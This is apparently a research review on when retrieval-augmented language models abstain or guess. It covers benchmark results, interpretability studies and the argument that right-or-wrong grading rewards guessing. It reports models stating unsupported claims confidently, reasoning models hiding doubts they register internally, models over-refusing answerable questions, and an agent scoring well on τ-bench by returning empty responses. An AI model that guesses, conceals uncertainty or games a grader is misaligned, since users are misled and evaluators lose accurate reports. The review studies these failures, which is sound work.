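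Model size could also matter. Joren and colleagues found that smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even when the text was sufficient, so a seven-billion-parameter model may be easier to confuse. A better test would give large and small models the same questions and instructions and vary only the documents: none, irrelevant, on-topic but insufficient, and sufficient.

The instructions may be the largest difference. A model told to answer only from the documents should abstain when they are useless, even if it could answer correctly without them, while a model allowed to use its own knowledge should answer. The same refusal is therefore correct under the first prompt and over-refusal under the second.

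### Partly covered questions

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot shows how much one sentence of instruction can matter. It covers questions that the material answers only in part, a common situation that a single score per question hides. One of its two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, is newer than any in Joren and colleagues' study.

Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Each came with six versions of the reference material, covering one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases. Many of the partial versions contained a trap. One said that a visa holder must pay the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to NHS care. It didn't say what the payment buys, but a reader might easily conclude that healthcare was then free for the whole family.

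Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, and a judge model marked each part of each answer separately. When the prompt only introduced the reference material, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

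The original rates don't show how often the models were wrong, because the judge counted any claim that went beyond the material, even a true one. The first prompt also included no instruction against using their own knowledge. A correct answer from the model's training could help a student, but immigration rules change often enough that a remembered figure may be out of date, and the student can't tell from the answer that it was remembered.

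The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which now failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material covered. Haiku showed no such loss. But both models sometimes made firmer claims than the material did. Where it said that many job sites prohibit bots, an answer might be a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. These errors are easy to miss because the answer comes from the right passage.

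Added or strengthened claims are also hard to identify consistently. Haiku, the first judge, found them in only 2% of the covered parts of its own answers once the instruction was in place, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same parts. In a blind check of 30 parts, Mohammadi's labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. The large fall in gap-filling also appeared when Sonnet was the judge, with final rates of 2% and 9%, so that result is much more secure than the exact number of strengthened claims.

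This is a small study of two models on 30 cases by one writer, and the models had no search tool. Mohammadi also cites Setiawan (2026), who found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

### Misleading and conflicting results

SealQA, a benchmark by Pham and colleagues, tests how models handle misleading evidence. The researchers labelled each of the 254 questions in its larger set by what a search usually returns. "Conflicting" results mix correct and misleading answers, and "unhelpful" results contain no correct answers. The next table compares accuracy on the two groups with and without search.

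| Model | Unhelpful, no search | Unhelpful, search | Conflicting, no search | Conflicting, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10.9% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 9.1% | 23.6% | 12.5% |

Search roughly halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the searches and pasted Google's results into the prompt, so the model didn't choose its own queries. The losses were mostly on questions that the model had a fair chance of answering from training. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The drop resembles Qwen's loss of correct answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, although DeepSeek-R1 is about a hundred times larger.

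Some of the lost answers may have become abstentions. Pham and colleagues note that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout declined questions more often than GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3.

Pham and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that unhelpful results do more harm than conflicting ones. All three models in the table already did slightly worse on the "unhelpful" questions without search, and DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly as much on the other group (11.1 percentage points) as on that one (11.8).

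Models that run their own searches did better. GPT-5 scored 37.8% on the full set without search and 63.8% with it. Even o3, an older model, got 30.0% of the "unhelpful" questions right with search. That label describes what an ordinary query returns, so a model that rewrites its query may find a page the first search missed. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after they had published the questions, so it may have seen some of the answers in training or found them online. Still, the 26-point gain suggests that bad initial results are a much smaller obstacle for a model that can keep searching than for one that gets a single set of results.

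Extra pages can lower accuracy even when one of them has the answer. In another version of the test, Pham and colleagues hid one useful document among distractors that looked relevant but didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30, while the newer GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The useful document's position in the prompt made little difference, so the "lost in the middle" effect may have faded in newer models, although models still failed to recognize the useful document.

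### Questions without an answer

Some searches fail because the information needed isn't there to find. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 sets of questions, many of which a model should not answer directly. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A search could confirm the dosage rule but could not find the weight of that dog.

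The benchmark covers six situations. The answer may be unknown to anyone, may have changed since the model's training, or may depend on personal opinion. The question may rest on a false premise, its background information may lack a necessary detail, or the user's intention may be unclear. The researchers made some of the missing-detail questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. The models had no search tool, but these problems put them in much the same position as a model whose retrieved text lacks a fact it needs.

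The main score is the share of such questions on which the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification or warning that information is missing. Another model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention scores ranged from almost perfect to almost zero across the models and question sets, and one of the worst results came from a medical set. Larger models were barely better than small ones. Among versions of Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Models that answered more questions correctly also did not always abstain more often when they should have.

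Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention dropped by 24% on average, and it dropped even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which this kind of training concentrates. Often the model invented the missing detail and then solved the completed problem. When the researchers gave one of the models more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another.

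The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models that internally recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If that is right, at least some of these errors come from how a model turns its reasoning into an answer, not from a failure to notice that information is missing.

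Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in Tülu, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages of post-training, except when background information was missing. Abstention then got worse in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check. They suspect that rewarding only clear-cut correct answers pushes a model to always give a definite answer.

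This evidence comes from only two pairs of models, which are now old, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. As in Mohammadi's pilot, instructions helped. A prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

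### Failed searches in commercial products

Experiments with supplied documents leave out much of what happens in a commercial chatbot, which has its own search engine and hidden instructions. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight such products: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini.

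The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They then asked each chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find with Google, but they may have been harder for the chatbots to find because some publishers blocked their crawlers.

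The chatbots were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Some invented web addresses, and others cited copies of an article on other sites rather than the original. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. Several chatbots also seemed to read pages from publishers that had asked them not to, so blocking crawlers didn't always make a search come back empty.

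Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the test is a poor guide to how often these products were wrong in everyday use. They have also changed a great deal since March 2025. But the task makes a failed search easy to recognize, because a chatbot either finds a page containing the excerpt or it doesn't. If it doesn't, it can say that its search found no match without implying that the article does not exist. The paid chatbots gave more answers that were confidently wrong than the free versions did, though they might have been expected to report failed searches more reliably.

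## Why can retrieved text make a model less willing to abstain?

Documents lowered abstention in Joren and colleagues' tests, but ten irrelevant passages raised it in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Any explanation has to fit both results. Text on the right topic may raise a model's confidence even when the text doesn't contain the answer. The prompt may also imply that the documents contain an answer, or the model may combine fragments of the text with what it remembers from training. These could all happen at once, but the evidence for the last two is thin.

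### Text that looks like an answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%. They gave two models, each with about eight billion parameters, a passage containing the answer, then added two passages that didn't help. Average confidence rose whether the added passages were on topic or unrelated to the question, and the models' stated confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

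The passage with the answer stayed in the prompt throughout, so this was not a failed search, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure abstention. Evidence that confidence affects abstention comes from a different model, GPT-4o. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that a rise of 10 percentage points in GPT-4o's confidence lowers its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, so a passage that raised its confidence from 72% to 82% could make it more likely to answer than to abstain.

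Not all text reduces abstention. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024), random text made models much more likely to abstain on every set of questions but one. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result better than Joren and colleagues' suggestion that any text may raise confidence.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, compared different kinds of unhelpful passage. They gave a model one passage that lacked the answer and told it to reply with a fixed "no response" phrase if the passage didn't answer the question. The distracting effect of a passage is

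1 − p(no response | question, passage),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. The measure also counts correct answers from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it only to rank passages for the same question.

One of their questions is which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). One misleading passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. With this passage, the chance that a model answered instead of abstaining was at least 97% for the three models with three billion parameters, 31–44% for those with seven or eight billion, and 4% for the one with 70 billion. With another passage, about films that used other songs by the same singer, the chance was 3% or less for six of the seven models and 34% for the other.

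Across the questions, of the passages the researchers had a language model write, those only on a related topic were the least distracting, and those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average. A passage is therefore more distracting when it contains something that could pass for an answer than when it is only on topic.

Real search results were among the most distracting passages, especially those the search system ranked highest. Reranking made the top results even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage the search system ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model. If so, improving the search system will make its failures rarer but harder for the model to recognize.

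### What the prompt implies

People usually hand over documents because they contain something useful, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to answer as if the documents in a RAG prompt do too. A direct test would keep the documents the same and change only the prompt's description of them, for example from "the answer is in these pages" to "these pages may not help".

The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which added hints to the conversation before the model answered. When the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier message from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 points for gpt-oss. An insistent message from the user raised abstention in some models, by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the hint.

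The increase may have occurred because the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim. A model that can't confirm a claim may reply that it can't tell, which the researchers counted as an abstention. They changed the speaker and the wording together, so they couldn't separate the effect of pressure from that of the request. The experiment shows that the rest of the conversation can greatly change how often a model abstains, but it didn't test whether supplying documents implies that they contain an answer.

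### Mixing the text with memory

In Joren and colleagues' tests, models sometimes reached the right answer by combining information from the retrieved text with information learned in training. The same process could produce a wrong answer if the learned information is wrong or doesn't belong with the text. It would also make models less likely to abstain, because they would need to supply only the missing part of the answer.

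There is little direct evidence of this. In one of Amiraz and colleagues' tests, the small model Falcon-3-3B received a passage linking the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*, followed by the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and answered with the second film. The model took a name from the text and left out the statement that it was wrong, but nothing indicates that its memory contributed.

Another result suggests that bad passages can keep a model from using what it remembers. When none of the passages contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 39.8% of questions right on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. After training on 800 questions from a different set, with highly distracting passages in the prompts, it got 68.9% right. It probably knew many of the answers already, because so little training could hardly have taught it that many new facts. These figures don't separate wrong answers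 from abstentions, so they don't show how often the passages led the model to guess.

### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations and change them to see how its answers change. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic, the model's developer. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

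A group of "can't answer" features, active by default, leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognize the name and declined to answer.

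When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. These changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The features are therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

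The same failure can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This could also explain why Fan and colleagues found that models invented details more often about real but obscure items than about made-up ones.

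None of these prompts contained retrieved documents, so it is only a hypothesis that the same thing happens in RAG. A page about Batkin's family and career might make the name seem familiar and suppress the "can't answer" features, even if the page never mentioned a sport. Researchers could test this by measuring the features with and without such a page in the prompt.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

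Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Many of their prompts did contain documents. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers calculated

margin = highest score for a word that starts an answer − highest score for a word that starts an abstention.

The second group consists of 17 words, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and the first contains all other words. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases.

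The table shows the two kinds of error, averaged over the ten models from the results for each one.

| Question set | Text in the prompt | Answered when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | None | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A passage | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | Several documents | 10% | 42% |

The unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions come with passages that are on topic but don't support an answer, and the unanswerable MuSiQue prompts lack one of the documents needed. The models guessed most often on one of these sets with text and least often on the other. The question sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the text, but the results don't suggest that documents always encourage guessing.

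Next, the researchers looked for the parts of each model that control this choice. They made the strength of selected parts adjustable and searched for settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the settings towards their maximum, and separately towards their minimum, and kept the parts whose settings resisted the push. They call these parts the commit-abstain circuit, which made up about 5% of a typical model.

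When the researchers amplified the parts of the circuit that they labelled "abstention-promoting" up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models were about to answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the "commitment-promoting" parts had the reverse effect, so each change reduced one type of error but increased the other.

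Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up in a model's earlier layers, and that a later push to abstain is often too weak to reverse it. But removing the "commitment-promoting" parts, which on this account should have made the models abstain more, switched 31.7% of all cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way.

Some of the confusion comes from the labels. A part counts as "commitment-promoting" if it pushes towards an answer more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a part may therefore help the model tell the two apart, and removing it can make the model lose that ability and answer more often. The circuit clearly affects whether the model answers or abstains, but it is less certain that a strong early push towards answering is followed by a weak late correction.

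The experiment also did not compare the same question with and without documents, so the idea that an unhelpful page strengthens the early push to answer is a hypothesis.

### Do models register that the evidence is missing?

A model's internal activity can hold information that its answer doesn't reflect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. It was right 81% of the time, while the models' own choices to answer or abstain were right 69% of the time. A classifier trained on other, randomly chosen parts of the models was also right only 69% of the time.

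Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, ran a similar test with five documents in every prompt. For each of 2,391 questions, they wrote three versions of the document set. One version included a document that gave the answer, one didn't, and one included two documents that contradicted each other. They replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

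For each of 16 models, the researchers recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A simple classifier then used the activity in one layer to label the documents as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. It was right 69% of the time for the smallest model and 91% for the best two, compared with 33% for random guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 36%, so superficial clues in the wording can't easily explain the result.

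Many of the models still answered when the prompt told them to refuse if the documents were insufficient. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the right kind of response only 32–34% of the time with four such prompts, although the classifier scored 91%. But this was a base model, without post-training, so its failure to refuse may only mean that it had never learned to follow such instructions.

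To find out whether the models used this information, Huq and colleagues copied one layer's activity from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt with insufficient documents into one with sufficient documents. This substantially changed 63–83% of the generated texts. They conclude that the activity influences what the model writes but doesn't fully explain it. The copied activity also contains much besides information about whether the documents are sufficient, so the texts may have changed for other reasons.

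The classifiers did worse on more realistic material. On a set of ordinary RAG examples, where they only had to decide whether to answer or refuse, four of them scored 84–92%. But their macro-F1, which weights the "answer" and "refuse" groups equally, was 0.63–0.65 out of 1. This suggests that most examples belonged to one group and that the classifiers did much worse on the other. Accuracy also fell with longer prompts, from 84% with five documents to 72% with twenty for one small Llama model.

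Other researchers have used internal activity to predict whether an answer will be correct, rather than whether the documents are sufficient. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports reasonably accurate predictions for Qwen3 models, with better results for the 14-billion-parameter version than for the smallest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions after accounting for each question's difficulty. It could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A classifier that seems to detect a model's doubt may therefore partly be detecting hard questions.

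### A missing reason or a missing ability

If a model detects that the evidence is insufficient but answers anyway, it lacks a reason to abstain, which an instruction or a different reward might provide. Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction removed Claude Haiku 4.5's unsupported claims, so the model could evidently recognize those gaps in the evidence. This result doesn't show whether the usual rewards discourage models from acting on that ability.

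If a model doesn't detect that the retrieved text lacks the information needed to answer a question, it can't abstain at the right time. Rewarding abstention may just make it refuse more questions, whether or not the text supports an answer. The model would need to judge evidence better, or the system would need a separate check on the documents.

Some models fall between these cases. When Huq and colleagues told the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that it could refuse, it responded correctly to 97% of the insufficient document sets but only 41% of the sufficient ones. The classifier, which used the same model's internal activity, got 93% and 86% right. The model had the information it needed to separate the two but refused too often, so a stronger reason to abstain would probably make it perform worse.

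## Why does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing even with search?

A model that detects a failed search may still guess instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards this guessing. They published the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

Most tests use right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students facing a hard exam question. Students score higher on average if they guess than if they leave the question blank, because a guess is sometimes right. This grading also rewards specific answers. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for a date would normally mark it wrong.

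### Observation 1 and its proof

Kalai and colleagues call the formal version of this argument Observation 1. For a given question, R is the set of plausible responses, which they assume is finite. Some of these responses, the subset A, are abstentions. A grader g scores each response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response.

The model knows these rules but doesn't know which response earns the point. Its beliefs about the answer therefore take the form of a probability distribution ρ over the possible graders. Observation 1 states that, for any question and any ρ,

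A ∩ argmax E[g(r)] = ∅,

where the expected score E[g(r)] is an average over graders drawn from ρ, and argmax picks out the responses r in R with the highest expected score. In words, an abstention is never among the best-scoring responses.

The proof is short. An abstention scores 0 with every grader, so its expected score is 0. Every grader gives 1 to at least one answer, so if we add up each answer's probability of being right, the total is at least 1:

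Σ P(g(r) = 1) ≥ P(g(r) = 1 for at least one r) = 1.

If there are K possible answers, at least one has a probability of 1/K or more of being correct. The expected score for giving that answer equals its probability, which is higher than the 0 points for abstaining. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday still has an expected score of at least 1/365 if it names a date.

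*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing helps more on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. An open question may have millions of possible answers, so guessing brings a noticeable gain only if the model has some information about which are likely.

The distribution ρ describes what the grader will accept, which may differ from the truth. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, including 57% of those in its virology section. When the answer key is wrong, the answer that earns the point is false.

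### What search changes

The proof holds whether the model's beliefs come from its weights, from ten retrieved pages or from both. A successful search moves most of the probability onto one answer, while a failed search may leave it spread over many. In both cases, abstaining scores 0 and some answer has a positive expected score. The preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech notes that right-or-wrong grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails" to produce a confident answer.

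Misleading search results don't change this, because a wrong answer never scores lower than abstaining, however poor the evidence for it. If a bad page leads the model to a wrong answer, the model scores 0, the same as if it had abstained.

Suppose a model with search takes a test of 100 questions. Search settles 80 of them, and the model answers those with 95% accuracy. On the other 20 the search fails, and the model's best guess is right 10% of the time.

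| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78% |
| Abstain when search fails | 76 | 4 | 20 | 95% |

Under either policy, the model gets 76 of the 80 settled questions right and 4 wrong. Guessing on the remaining 20 adds 2 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. The model that always answers therefore ranks two points higher on accuracy, although it makes more than five times as many errors.

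More generally, if search fails on a share f of the questions and the best guess is then right with probability q, guessing adds f × q to accuracy and f × (1 − q) to the error rate. With q at 10%, cutting the share of failed searches from 20% to 5% reduces the gain in accuracy from 2 points to 0.5, and cutting it to 1% reduces the gain to 0.1. Guessing never lowers accuracy, and it raises accuracy unless search never fails or the guess has no chance of being right. Each extra correct answer still comes with nine extra errors, however rarely search fails. That ratio might even get worse as search improves, since the questions on which a very good search engine fails are probably also hard to guess.

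Half a point can still matter in a close ranking. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% and a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Abstaining on a handful of failed searches could determine which of the two ranks higher.

The example assumes that the model can detect which searches have failed. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward this ability, because a model that can't detect failed searches, and so answers every question, also scores 78. If a developer improves a model's ability to judge whether its evidence is sufficient, and the model uses that ability only to abstain, its accuracy won't rise and will probably fall slightly.

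### Ten popular benchmarks

Observation 1 would matter little in practice if few tests used this grading. Kalai and colleagues checked the tests behind four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two belong to single benchmarks: SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. Removing duplicates left ten benchmarks.

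| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or a match with the reference answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Match with the reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Automatic checks on the text or code | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

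Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses real conversations with users and rates each response on a ten-point scale. A poor response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair one that has some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

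The count of nine includes some tests on which admitting ignorance makes little sense. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing more than 300 words without using a comma. A model that replies "I don't know" has not done the task. The survey also covers only the most prominent leaderboards. HELM's much larger collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. In one of the test's questions, a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb.

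Many of the benchmarks use a language model for grading, which can raise the expected score from guessing slightly above what the proof implies. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems.

### How search benchmarks treat a failed search

None of the ten benchmarks was designed to test search, so the survey doesn't show how developers score models that can search. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam under "Agentic search", and both still score answers as right or wrong.

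BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, written so that a single search won't find the answer. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, gives an invented example that asks for a 1995 film identified only through an actress who married a World Cup footballer. A language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect, and accuracy is the share of all questions marked correct. An agent that reports finding no such film gets the same score as one that makes up a title. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, which compares search engines by running the same model with each, also counts only whether the final answer matches.

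BrowseComp does require the model to state its confidence in each answer. A separate measure, calibration error, compares these figures with how often the model was right, but they don't affect its accuracy score. A model could guess, say it is only 5% confident, and still get full credit if the guess was correct. This is an important limit on the argument. Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering and gives no points for honesty about uncertainty, but it doesn't require the model to present its answer as fact.

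Publishing calibration error alongside accuracy doesn't fill that gap, because calibration error doesn't measure false statements. Kalai and colleagues, discussing its use in Humanity's Last Exam, give two extreme cases: a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

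Search failures are common on these questions, at least for older models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses 830 BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so researchers can change only the search engine. GPT-5 got 55.9% right with a search engine that matched keywords and 70.1% with one that used embeddings. GPT-4.1 got only 14.6% right with the keyword engine, but 93.5% when its prompt contained all the relevant documents. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, which is when a user would most want to hear that the search had found nothing.

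The published accuracy figures don't show how often the models abstained. GPT-5 missed 30% of the questions with the better search engine, and those misses could all be wrong answers or could include many abstentions. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) tests a new retrieval method on the same benchmark and uses the same official scoring.

Humanity's Last Exam began as a test without search, and adding tools doesn't change how answers are scored, with one exception. In the version with tools, Anthropic counted an answer as incorrect if the model appeared to have found it on a page about the test itself. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 56.8% right from reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and other tools. Even with tools, the model earned nothing on more than a third of the questions, and a different guess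 on any of them could have raised the score but not lowered it.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to guess. In *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), an agent fills in the cells of a table from web research, with up to 200 tool calls and 30 minutes for each task. A correct value with its derivation scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and a "marginally relevant attempt" 0.25. A cell left empty when the budget runs out scores 0. An agent with no good evidence can earn a quarter of a point for a wrong figure, which makes guessing more attractive than under right-or-wrong grading. The agent doesn't see the scoring rule, so it can't adapt to it during the test, but its developers can read the rule beforehand.

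The same problem affects agents that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a review of such tests, cites an observation that the usual graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. It also cites an exception, a benchmark called τ-bench, whose grader accidentally rewarded doing nothing. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on it, more than GPT-4o.

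### Tests that do reward abstention

Some tests of retrieval reward abstention. *MARO* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions about Korean policy reports, including ten that the reports don't answer. On those ten, a clear refusal earns full credit. Observation 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an abstention always scores 0. After a failed search, the model should abstain if the probability that the reports don't answer the question is higher than the probability that its best guess is right.

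One system in the *MARO* test refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. Two other systems beat it on the answerable questions by about 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The ten unanswerable questions can shift a system's overall average by up to 0.2 points, which is enough to reverse a lead of that size. But because there are only ten, the result depends on a handful of responses.

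How careful a system looks also depends on what the grader counts as a refusal. Another system usually responded that the reports lacked the answer, then gave related information anyway. If the grader counts this as a refusal, the system looks careful; otherwise, it appears to answer questions without evidence. The automatic judge and human reviewers agreed on whether a response was a refusal in only 45 of the 80 compared cases.

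Other tests take points off for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval systems and subtracts four points for each wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lower the expected score.

Even when a test records errors separately, people reporting its results may focus on accuracy. AA-Omniscience has both a net score and an accuracy score, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual knowledge by accuracy alone.

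### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues show the effect of right-or-wrong grading by repeating OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini with two prompts. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
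| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Scoring explained | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Scoring explained | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the plain prompt, o4-mini again has higher accuracy, by 4.6 points, but makes far more errors. When the prompt explains the scoring, GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points ahead. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini evidently scored lower on the plain prompt because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

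The second prompt led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, with about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, the added guesses were right about 9% of the time, close to the 10% in the worked example. It had abstained on those questions with the plain prompt, which avoided almost ten errors for each correct answer it missed.

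The models seem to have answered without web search, since Kalai and colleagues used default settings and the scores are far below the 90% or more that models with search have reached on this test. With search, GPT-5-mini would have had fewer questions to abstain on, so the change would have been smaller. GPT-5-mini also guessed when the prompt told it to, as a model trained to follow instructions should, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary tests cause guessing.

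### The best score and the actual response

Observation 1 identifies the response with the highest expected score, but it doesn't show how strongly any model is pushed towards that response. A test score can affect a model's behaviour only through what its developers do with the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for test scores when they choose training data, model designs and training methods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes how a benchmark scores answers from what training rewards, and notes that changing the scoring changes the training reward only if the benchmark is also used as training data.

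For search agents, the connection may be more direct. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that developers train most of the leading agents with an outcome reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Observation 1 then applies to the training reward itself, even without a leaderboard.

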